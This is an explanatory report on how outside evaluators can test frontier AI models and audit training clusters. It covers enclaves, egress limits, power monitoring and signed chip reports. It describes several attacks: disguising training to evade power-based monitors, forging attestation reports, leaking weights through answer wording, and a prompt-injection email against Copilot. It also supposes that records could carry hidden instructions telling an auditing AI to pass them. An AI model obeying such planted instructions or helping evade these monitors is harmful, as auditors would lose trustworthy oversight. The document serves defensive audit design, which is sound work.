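Once a developer and an evaluator have agreed on what the evaluator needs to see, they have to decide where the model will run and what may leave the machine. The same fine-tuning test could run on the evaluator's computers, on the developer's, or on hardware that keeps each side from seeing the other's material. Developers use some of these arrangements every day, while others have barely been tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

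### Five ways to give access

An evaluator who receives a copy of the weights can run any test for as long as they like without showing the developer the questions. But the developer loses control of the copy, as Meta did when LLaMA leaked in 2023. Hurel and colleagues quote a letter in which two US senators told Meta that it had released the model without "restricting access to the underlying data, software, and model". Apparently nothing technical stopped an approved recipient from passing on the files.

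Developers now rarely take this risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Double Blind Evals* that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) secret.

With an API, the weights stay where they are, and the evaluator sends questions from their own computer and gets answers back. The developer can add functions such as log-probabilities or fine-tuning. This is cheap, because developers already run APIs for their customers. But the developer can read every question, and if the questions end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it has seen them. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models they tested. A promise not to keep logs helps, but the evaluator has to trust the developer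 to honor it.

A remote desktop hosted by the developer lets evaluators run their own code alongside the model, so they can study its internals without taking a copy. The developer can still see the tests. The evaluators' code also poses a security risk, since a program that can read a model's activations may be able to read its weights too.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the agreed results come out. Of the five arrangements, only this one tries to keep each side's secrets from the other by technical means.

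The last option is a supervised room on the developer's premises, where the evaluator works on a machine with no outside connection and leaves their phone at the door. The evaluator could see very sensitive material and question the engineers who produced it, but can still remember what they read, and the developer's staff can watch what they test. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site evaluation but thought it unfeasible at the time. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), evaluators in most outside evaluations have still not had access to developers' live internal systems.

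In the example of the removed biology knowledge, an API is enough for the first two steps. The evaluator needs a remote desktop, an enclave or a room only to examine the model's internals or to keep the test questions secret.

### Which beamline controls carry over

Hurel and colleagues group their recommended controls for each threat as technical, procedural or contractual. They make the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for nearly everything else. Their list has no separate entry for model manipulation, even though they consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. The closest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning" (fine-tuning in an isolated environment), which they list under jailbreaks.

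The table pairs the controls at BioMAX and Diamond with their nearest counterparts in that list. Hurel and colleagues did not compare their controls with those of synchrotrons, so the pairings and the verdicts are inferences.

| At the beamline | In RUSI's list | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| **Time-limited account:** network access opens and closes with the beamtime | Automatic expiry of logins, termination checklists, searches for dormant accounts | Carries over |
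| **Two-step login:** password and one-time code | Multi-factor authentication, hardware security keys | Needs strengthening: require hardware keys |
| **Dedicated server:** users can reach only the processing cluster from it | No-export environments, secure enclaves, sandboxed fine-tuning | Needs strengthening: restrict what leaves as well as what users can reach |
| **Restricted tools:** no dangerous control software | Least privilege, API functions limited to the agreed task | Needs strengthening: evaluators bring their own code |
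| **Staff presence:** staff prepare the session and can remove a user | Session logging and review, monitoring for unusual activity | Needs strengthening: add an automatic cut-off |
| **Queued requests:** users submit a form instead of giving live commands | API functions limited to the agreed task | Carries over, if the evaluator can check that the developer ran the request |
| **Free download:** users take all their data home | No-export environments, data destruction requirements | Fails |

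Time limits on remote accounts carry over to AI models because they work the same way whatever system the user logs in to. The developer should also set any copy of the model it made for the evaluation to be deleted when the account expires.

Restricting the tools is harder. Staff at BioMAX can list the dangerous commands because the beamline has a fixed set of motors and shutters. An evaluator studying a model's internals writes new code for each question, so the developer can't list every harmful program in advance and has to control which functions the code can call and where the output can go.

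Staff supervision also works differently, because a developer's staff would be watching someone test their employer's product and might not react in time to stop a theft. One compromise would be to monitor connections, commands and the amount of data leaving, with an automatic cut-off, while keeping the test questions out of the developer's logs.

Queued requests may be the most useful idea to borrow, although RUSI's list has no exact equivalent. The evaluator needs a way to check that the developer did the work, like the invented facts in the biology example.

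### When the machine itself can leave

The most valuable part of an AI model is a set of files, which can be copied over a network, unlike BioMAX's storage ring and sample robot. An AI developer must therefore start by closing or narrowing the kind of open outgoing connection that makes it convenient for BioMAX users to take their images home.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, or weights, and the developer stores each in one byte (eight bits). A thief then has to move eight trillion bits, which takes about 93 days at one megabit a second or about 25 years at ten kilobits a second.

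| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights | Share copied in four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 30% |
| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 0.3% |

Four weeks is roughly the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues recommend as a minimum. Even under the one-megabit limit, a thief could take almost a third of the model in that time. A thief who first compressed the weights to four bits each could take 60%, although the compressed copy might perform a little worse.

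These times are also for a single connection. If the limit applies to each login and a thief controls ten, 93 days falls to about nine. The developer should therefore cap the total for the whole evaluation and enforce the cap on a separate device that nobody can change from inside the session. The cap protects only the network, so it would not stop someone from walking out with a disk.

A link of ten kilobits a second carries about 1,250 characters of plain text every second, which is plenty for reading a model's answers but far too little for exporting its activations. If each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, a 1,000-token document passing through 100 layers produces two gigabytes, which would take over 18 days to send. An evaluator who wants to study activations therefore has to analyze them where the model runs and export only the findings, such as a probe's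 score for each question.

### Imitating a model from its answers

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the session. It protects the weights because they are enormous and the evaluator doesn't need to export them. But the evaluator usually does need to export the model's answers, and someone can still use those to train an imitation, a technique known as distillation.

A limit of ten kilobits a second would delay theft of the model's weights for 25 years, but it would hardly slow an attempt to distill the model. At that rate, someone could send out about three gigabytes of text in four weeks. That is roughly 750 million tokens, assuming four characters per token, and more than twice as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their filtered models.

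The imitation can be valuable even though it would not be an exact copy. The imitator needs a capable model to start from, and the imitation may lack abilities that the collected answers didn't show. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models by querying them on a large scale. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI was alleging misuse of its API, not a break-in.

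Recommended safeguards include reviewing evaluators' queries for suspicious patterns, watermarking the model's output and banning evaluators from collecting answers for distillation, which means using them to train another model. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that could help the developer recognise its model's text later, but it doesn't prevent copying. A cap on the number of questions would do more to prevent it, though it could also stop a thorough evaluation, which may need tens of thousands of questions.

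Another approach is to grade the answers on the protected machine and release only the scores. This would suit a multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Bio. It works less well when the evaluator has to read long answers to judge whether they are dangerous.

An evaluator adds little risk to a model that is already on sale, since any customer can also collect its answers. The risk is greater when the evaluator can see something customers can't, such as log-probabilities, the model's full reasoning or a helpful-only version. Developers should focus their restrictions on this additional access.

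### How a secure enclave works

An enclave has to convince two parties, neither of whom may be in the room, that it will keep their secrets. Trask and colleagues and the French cybersecurity agency, in ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), describe much the same process:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
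2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's operator sees only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
4. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints. This is remote attestation.
5. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to run. Each also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
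6. The report includes a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Only at this point does the developer send the weights and the evaluator send the tests.
7. The enclave runs the code that both have approved, releases the agreed results and shuts down, destroying the memory key.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the expected software is running. Attestation will still succeed if that software has an administrator login or sends copies of its data elsewhere, so both sides need to be able to inspect the code. Ideally, the source is public and anyone who builds it gets an identical file, which lets a single honest outsider expose a substitution.

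Developers may not want to show their code, because it can reveal the model's architecture. Trask and colleagues let them hide parts of it, provided that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. Evaluators can hide parts of their analysis code in the same way. The restriction applies to individual functions rather than whole tools, which evaluators need in order to run new code.

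### The first double-blind evaluations

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and AISI. The trial used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was GPT-2, which was already old, and the test used five rows from a biology dataset.

Google DeepMind announced a trial with confidential model weights and test questions in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explained that until then either the evaluator had to hand over the questions or the developer had to hand over the weights. In the trial, Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, into an enclave on its own cloud service. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with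 questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran, because removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The side that hosts the enclave can also switch it off, but it has no other special powers.

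Google was thus the developer, the cloud provider and part of the verification process. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break them, which reassures an evaluator less when the cloud provider also made the model. The trial is good evidence that two organisations can keep real secrets from each other during routine work, and can keep test questions from accidentally leaking into training data. It is weaker evidence that an evaluator could detect deliberate cheating by Google. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or OpenMined, so a trial by a developer with no stake in the technology would be useful.

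The evaluators also had only black-box access, and the model was small enough to run on one graphics processor. A larger model would need enclaves on many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next step. They found that legal agreements and code review were now a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

### The glass-box design

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, proposes a way to study a model's internals inside an enclave. The enclave protects both the model and the tests. A standard set of instruments gives the evaluator signals from inside the model without revealing its raw parameters, and a governed exit limits and checks what leaves the enclave.

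Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, developed the plan in more detail. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, the instruments would let evaluators do four things:

- record the model's activations
- push the activations in a chosen direction and see how the answers change
- see which specialised parts of the model handle each input
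- calculate how small changes to the input would affect the result.

An evaluator checking a model for dangerous biology knowledge could train a probe on the model's activations, run it on the test questions and export a table of scores.

Leaving the parameters off the list of things a remote user can request is not enough to hide them. Part of a typical layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, so someone who sees enough inputs and the matching outputs can calculate the grid. Checks on the data leaving the session have to prevent this. Exporting that many outputs takes at least as much data as exporting the weights themselves, so a strict limit on volume guards against both.

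If the developer may block at the exit any result that it considers sensitive, it can also block one showing that the model is dangerous. The two sides should agree on the format and size of the results before the test, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes. A yes-or-no answer or a score reveals very little about the weights, so the developer would need a good reason to withhold one.

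The ICML paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production use, but its instruments still need to be built and tested. The paper suggests starting with a small pilot facility and describes three ways of dividing control between the parties, intended to encourage more developers to take part.

### What the protection costs in speed

Enclaves slow a model only slightly in ordinary use. Trask and colleagues, citing the chip manufacturer NVIDIA, put the computing overhead below 5%. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research project that built its own attestation and secure connection for a small Llama model, found that these added a single-digit percentage overhead, on top of that of the enclave hardware.

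An enclave slows a model more when testers look inside it than in ordinary use. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave on eight graphics processors with AISI's tool for reading activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time in these tests, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use.

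The reason is the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processors. Normally the software records a long sequence of instructions and replays it with a single command. The tool for reading activations has to interrupt the model after each layer, so the main processor sends every instruction separately, and the enclave encrypts each exchange.

The percentages leave out the time lost by giving up the recorded sequence, which happens with or without an enclave. For another model, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The run with both took almost five times as long as the normal run, and the tool caused most of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could interrupt only the layers under study. Even at the present speed, an evaluator could probably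 get through a few thousand questions, though someone with a week might have to choose which ones to examine closely.

### How enclaves can fail

ANSSI considers enclaves a useful extra layer of defence but not secure enough against targeted, active attacks by a hostile administrator. The chip manufacturers' guarantees don't cover attacks by people with physical access to the machine, and hold only if nobody tampered with the chips before delivery. ANSSI therefore advises users concerned about these threats to run enclaves on dedicated hardware or choose a provider they trust. It also warns that the technology is difficult to use securely and lacks security certification.

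Physical attacks have become cheap. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract the attestation keys of Intel processors from machines that Intel's system reported as fully up to date. They could then forge attestation reports for software running without protection. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another.

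Google's trial used the same Intel technology and an NVIDIA processor. Nobody has suggested that the trial was attacked. To attack it, an outsider would first have to get into the data centre, but in an audit, one of the two parties may own the data centre. A developer that hosts the enclave could in principle forge the evidence the evaluator relies on, and an evaluator that hosts it could try to extract the weights.

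Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent these attacks, and Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current chips with an update. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that the machine is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors from a list. For a high-stakes evaluation, it would make sense to put the machine in a third party's data centre, record which processors it contains and let both sides inspect it before and after.

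Attestation also doesn't show whether the weights in the enclave belong to the model the company sells. It can confirm that they match a certain fingerprint, but the evaluator needs to know the fingerprint of the commercial model, which usually runs on servers the evaluator can't check. As a partial test, the evaluator can put the same questions to both versions, with the same filters and settings and with random variation switched off, and compare the answers. Large differences would need an explanation. Close agreement would be reassuring, although a developer could still have changed how the model behaves on questions that nobody compared.

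### Encrypted connections after December 2026

All the remote options depend on encryption to protect the connection. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These newer standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics.

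Both companies now aim to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they and six other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had supported the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

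Because the weak algorithms are still secret, an evaluator can't tell whether a particular VPN or remote desktop uses one. It is sensible to assume that someone could record an encrypted session now and read it later. This may not matter much for harmless questions, but it matters more for a list of ways around a model's safeguards or detailed answers about weapons.

The transfer in the enclave trial was even more sensitive, because Google sent the model's weights to the enclave over an encrypted connection. Anyone who recorded such a transfer and later broke the encryption would have the whole model. Developers should move these connections to post-quantum encryption before those that carry only questions and answers, or keep the transfer on a private network inside one building.

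Attestation relies on digital signatures, which may be among the affected methods. If they are, an attacker could forge a report without touching the chip. Replacing the signing system could take longer than updating a VPN, because the secrets it depends on are in the hardware. Anyone planning to use an enclave in 2027 should ask the manufacturer which signature method it uses and when a post-quantum version will be available.

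## Auditing a training cluster from a distance

Testing a model, even inside an enclave, tells an evaluator little about how the developer trained it or what else ran on the same chips. An auditor who wants to check claims about those things needs evidence from the cluster, and would want to establish:

- how many arithmetic operations the declared training run used
- whether the cluster also did training that the developer did not declare
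- which safeguards were active
- who could reach the weights.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer may have another cluster nobody knows about, which no audit of a single cluster can rule out. Like most researchers in this field, they were writing about agreements between states. A company is probably a less powerful opponent for an auditor than a government is, but it could use many of the same tricks if it had something to hide.

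In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity so that inspectors could check training runs afterwards. Researchers have since begun testing such ideas on real chips, though mostly one at a time.

### The developer's own records

A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, logs which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips. The developer can use this log to calculate chip-hours (one chip reserved for one hour). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which data-centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that a large enough share of their chip-hours was not used for a big training run.

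The developer produces all of these records. It could delete a job from them or label a training run as serving customers. They can also be misleading by accident, since a chip may be reserved for a job but sit idle. If the developer rents its cluster, the auditor can compare the records with the cloud company's bills. A developer that owns its cluster may have no outside record except electricity meter readings.

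The auditor can also have part of the declared work repeated. During training, developers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. The auditor picks two consecutive checkpoints, and a computer that both sides trust repeats the training from the first to check whether it produces the second. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version in which the provider records a hash for each block of training and the client repeats chosen blocks inside an enclave. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between machines. Because the provider computes the hashes itself, this check can show that a recorded run is consistent but can't reveal a run the provider never recorded.

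A developer could also cheat by declaring more computation than it performed. Baker and colleagues point out that it could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit code padded with calculations it never ran. The declared work would then appear to account for all the chip-hours available, while the developer could use some of them for something else. The researchers expect padded code to be the hardest of these tricks to catch.

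### What power measurements can show

During a large training run, the chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Answering customers' questions usually produces a less regular pattern.

The chips' built-in sensors can pick up such differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of NVIDIA chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, which fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A cloud company could use this method to check on its customers. The method is much weaker against the owner of a cluster, who could fake the readings because they pass through the owner's software. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume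 tamper-resistant hardware.

An auditor's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200 chip and used its readings to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was easiest to recognise when it updated the weights, because power draw briefly dipped.

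The researchers then tried to hide training from their own detector. The best disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model and mix this with ordinary inference. The detector caught it 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time once it also checked for the dip. The four disguises they tried cut training speed by 28–69%.

These detectors have to learn what training looks like, so they may miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work instead and had a program flag anything that didn't resemble it. On one H200 GPU, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

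The reference recording is the weak point, because the auditor has to make it on the operator's chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one kind of disguised training, and it raised no false alarms that would have revealed the problem. A test with undisguised training would not have revealed it either, because the monitor still detected undisguised training. An auditor would therefore need to control what runs during the recording and also test the monitor with disguised training.

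Installing a probe on every chip in a large cluster would be a big job, so metering a rack or a whole building is more realistic. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a building's power use and searched it for the rhythm of training, allowing for drift in that rhythm. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

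Of the eight simulated disguises, only greatly varying the amount of work between updates worked well. Its best version escaped detection in 73% of five-minute windows, but the detection method still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small real training experiment, this version needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

This looks promising for a run that lasts months, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, and no one has confirmed the results at a real facility. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, and large batches of inference can produce a similar rhythm. Auditors should therefore ask the operator about an alarm before making an accusation.

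### Why power can't measure the amount of computing

An auditor cannot work out how many operations a cluster performed from its energy use alone, because the same amount of energy can power different numbers of operations. The energy each operation needs depends on the number format, the values the chip is multiplying, where it stores them and its voltage, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much a cheating operator could hide. The operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible, while the auditor has to allow for an honest operator who did it expensively. The difference pays for hidden work:

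hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The range is the highest plausible value minus the lowest, and overhead includes cooling and idle power. The hidden work must also fit into the chip time the declared work leaves free.

With measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format; an A100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit integers as in the usual 16-bit format. The limit assumes the worst values of several quantities at once, which may be impossible for any real schedule, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy could still hide at least 41% of capacity.

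The limit fell to 5.9% when the auditor could repeat the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator accepted further restrictions. A power meter is therefore much more useful to an auditor who can also have work repeated. Even the 5.9% limit holds only if nobody has tampered with the meter and the declared work took place.

### Network traffic and signed reports

Network records can help show what left a cluster, but the developer's own routers produce them, so the developer could edit them or leave out a connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash everything that passed and give the auditor only the hashes. The auditor could later pick some of the hashes, and the developer would have to produce the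 matching data in a secure facility that checks it against the declared work.

Random checks would be enough. If the developer had falsified one record in a thousand, an auditor who checked 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The device is still a design. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre, but it would not directly prevent the work. A developer that used a secret model only inside the data centre might never need to send it out. Someone also has to make sure that no extra cable, radio link or disk bypasses the device.

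An auditor checking who could access the weights would start with the developer's login records and list of authorised accounts. These do not show whether people share passwords or have found another way in. The auditor could also ask to try an account that should not have access, and compare the logins with the traffic leaving the storage system.

An intruder who controls the servers could smuggle out a model's weights by encoding pieces of them in the word choice of its ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the answers if it had run correctly.

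*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a way to check for leaks after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm low. Some attacks that leaked a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only a few thousand to leak a short password.

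Signed reports from the chips could help show which safeguards were active. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the chip also holds a private key, that software can sign reports about what the chip is running. Baker and colleagues think that chip-level checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but they list severe problems, including untrusted suppliers and older chips that may need replacing. They also expect current enclaves to be hackable, and Chuang and colleagues have since confirmed this by forging reports.

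Even a genuine report covers only the chip that signed it. The auditor has to compare the reports with an inventory, because a missing report may mean that a chip is broken or doing something else. A report that a content filter has loaded doesn't show that every question passes through it. To check, the auditor could send harmless test questions through each route that customers and staff use, choosing questions that the filter should block.

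### Example: a third of the computing is missing

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is about the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 in a 16-bit format. They run for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40% of their peak speed on average:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The developer has declared one training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. That leaves 1.1 × 10^26 operations unexplained, about 36% of the total, or 77 million of the 216 million chip-hours. The gap is large enough to hide a major model, since a US executive order in force until January 2025 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations.

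The auditor should first ask where the 40% utilisation figure came from. If the real average was 26%, the declared run accounts for all the computation. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

To make cheating harder, they suggest assuming that the declared work ran efficiently. At 50% utilisation, the declared run would need only 111 million chip-hours, leaving almost half of the total unexplained. This assumption makes it harder for a developer to hide undeclared work by blaming slow software, but it also makes an honest developer with slow software look suspicious, so the gap justifies further questions but is not proof of cheating by itself.

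| Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|
| **Innocent:** the run was less efficient than 40% | Repeat part of it on the same type of chip and measure the speed |
| **Innocent:** the 40% includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory, while the declared total counts each only once | Ask what each figure counts, then check the code |
| **Innocent:** chips were idle or broken | Compare repair records with power readings from the same racks |
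| **Innocent:** crashed runs, small experiments and tests | Match the jobs to saved checkpoints and repeat a random sample |
| **Innocent:** the chips were answering customers | Compare chip-hours with the number of tokens served |
| **Worrying:** an undeclared training run | Look for the rhythm of training in jobs with other labels, and for checkpoints that belong to no declared run |
| **Worrying:** the declared run went on for longer than the developer admits | Compare the hash of the released model with that of the last declared checkpoint, and ask about any later training |
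| **Worrying:** an intruder or employee used the chips | Find out which accounts started the jobs and where they sent data |
| **Worrying:** someone altered the records | Compare them with the cloud company's bills or the electricity supplier's readings |

Several explanations may be true at once. A developer could easily have lost 15% to failures, spent 10% on experiments and overestimated its efficiency. The auditor should ask for a number for each explanation and check whether the numbers add up, because an answer like "we ran some experiments" could otherwise explain any amount.

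Power readings would help most in checking the claim that chips were idle. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a busy H100 and its share of the server use about one kilowatt. At that rate, 77 million chip-hours of work would take about 77 gigawatt-hours before cooling, which is hard to overlook.

They would help less if the chips were busy. If the A100 results applied to this cluster, a schedule that matched the expected energy use could hide 41% of capacity, or 3.2 × 10^26 operations, which is almost three times the gap. Under the strictest conditions, it could hide at most about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the gap. The auditor could then rule out a hidden run that filled the whole gap, but not one below that limit.

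Even perfectly balanced accounts would not rule out a second cluster. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s could train a model with 10^27 operations in two years. They would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites can readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts.

Small sites are harder to find. A group of 16 H100s uses as much power as about 20 American homes and runs day and night. That load would stand out on its own meter but could go unnoticed on a large factory's. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by over 80%. Only a utility or a government could make this comparison, so a company's auditor would have to rely on chip purchase records, staff interviews and whistleblowers.

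### Why the auditor's access should be read-only

In RUSI's matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as high-risk for both stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation. They call infrastructure credentials "high-value targets" and such lingering access to infrastructure the "hardest to detect and revoke".

They give few details, but the reasons are easy to guess. One administrator's login may open thousands of machines, so it is worth more to a thief than a login for a single model. An intruder with such a login can also create another account or schedule a program to run later, and cancelling the original login would not remove either one.

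They rate this access as a medium risk for model theft, model manipulation, weaponisation and accidental exposure, and a low risk for capability reconstruction and jailbreaks. The medium risks include tampering with the software that serves the model and hijacking chips for harmful work.

The category covers everything from hardware specifications and cooling data to full control of the infrastructure. Power readings don't let anyone log in to the cluster, so an auditor can avoid much of the danger by choosing the less risky items.

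Diamond gave staff working from home a read-only view of the accelerator, which is a useful model for auditing a training cluster. An auditor needs to see job, power and network records but has no reason to start or stop a training run. Read-only access also protects the auditor from being blamed for a crashed run or accused of altering the evidence.

However, someone could still steal a read-only account and use it to learn about the developer's plans. It would be safer for the cluster to send copies of the records to a separate machine, where the auditor reads them. The connection should carry data in only one direction, so that a thief who got into that machine could not use it to reach the cluster.

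The comparison is weaker on whether remote readings can be trusted. If an accelerator's control system reported a stable beam that wasn't there, scientists at every beamline would notice, and Diamond has no reason to deceive its own engineers. A cluster has no equivalent of the beam to check readings against, and its power use can look the same for different amounts of computing. An auditor who can only read the developer's dashboard therefore has to rely on what the developer's software displays.

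Read-only access therefore solves the security problem better than the evidence problem. The auditor also needs readings from instruments that the developer doesn't control, and the right to choose which work the developer must repeat. Neither requires the auditor to control the cluster. But someone has to install and protect the instruments, and Gargiulo and Kulp think their probe would probably need continuous on-site monitoring.

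### Letting a trusted AI model read the records

Some of the best evidence might also reveal the developer's methods. For example, an auditor could use training code to settle whether the chips repeated calculations, and job descriptions to learn what the missing chip-hours were for. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

Baker and colleagues describe how part of this might work. The developer would put its code and data into an enclave or a computer that both sides have secured. An AI model would check them for signs of cheating, such as padded calculations or training data with unexpected content. Only a small result would come out, perhaps "pass" or "fail". The enclave can then delete the model's working memory, whereas a human reader's memory can't be erased.

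In the example, the auditor might ask the model whether the jobs labelled as experiments really were small, separate experiments, and how many chip-hours they used. The developer would not have to reveal what it was experimenting on.

The model can judge only the records it receives. If the developer leaves out a secret run, an honest model may correctly report no problems in the rest. The auditor should first check that the records are complete, for example by comparing the total chip-hours they list with the power readings.

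The developer can also write records to manipulate the model that reads them. For example, a comment in the code might tell the model to ignore the next function. Hurel and colleagues describe a real attack of this type on Microsoft's Copilot, in which an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data. Limiting the model's output to a one-word result restricts what it can leak, but hidden instructions could still change that result from "fail" to "pass".

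Both sides also have to trust the model that reads the records. A developer's own model might favour the developer, and an auditor's model might have hidden instructions to extract secrets. An openly available model would be easier for both to inspect, but the developer could keep testing records on it until they passed. Keeping the model secret makes this harder, but the auditor then has to protect its weights from the developer.

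Limiting the output to one word makes mistakes hard to find. The developer can't challenge a "fail" without knowing the reason, and the auditor can't tell whether a "pass" came from careful reading. Allowing more questions would help, but each answer reveals a little more information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the two sides should agree on the number of questions in advance.

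Before relying on such a model, the auditor could test it on a mix of realistic records, some clean and some with hidden violations, and count the violations it misses and the clean records it wrongly flags. A skilled person should have tried to disguise some of the violations, since Kimpson's monitor passed an easy test but missed the harder case. The model should also be able to return "can't tell", which, for the missing third of the computing, would show the auditor which jobs to have repeated.

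## What regulators learned from remote inspections in the pandemic

Some instruments for auditing a cluster need a person to install and guard them, so an auditor has to decide when to go on site. The remote operation of synchrotrons offers little guidance on this decision, because synchrotrons welcomed their users, whereas an inspector may be looking for something the host wants to hide.

The pandemic restricted government inspectors' travel, and two agencies left good records of what they did: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which inspects factories that make medicines and medical devices, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Neither was dealing with AI, so the lessons below for AI audits are inferences from their experience.

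### Records and video at the FDA

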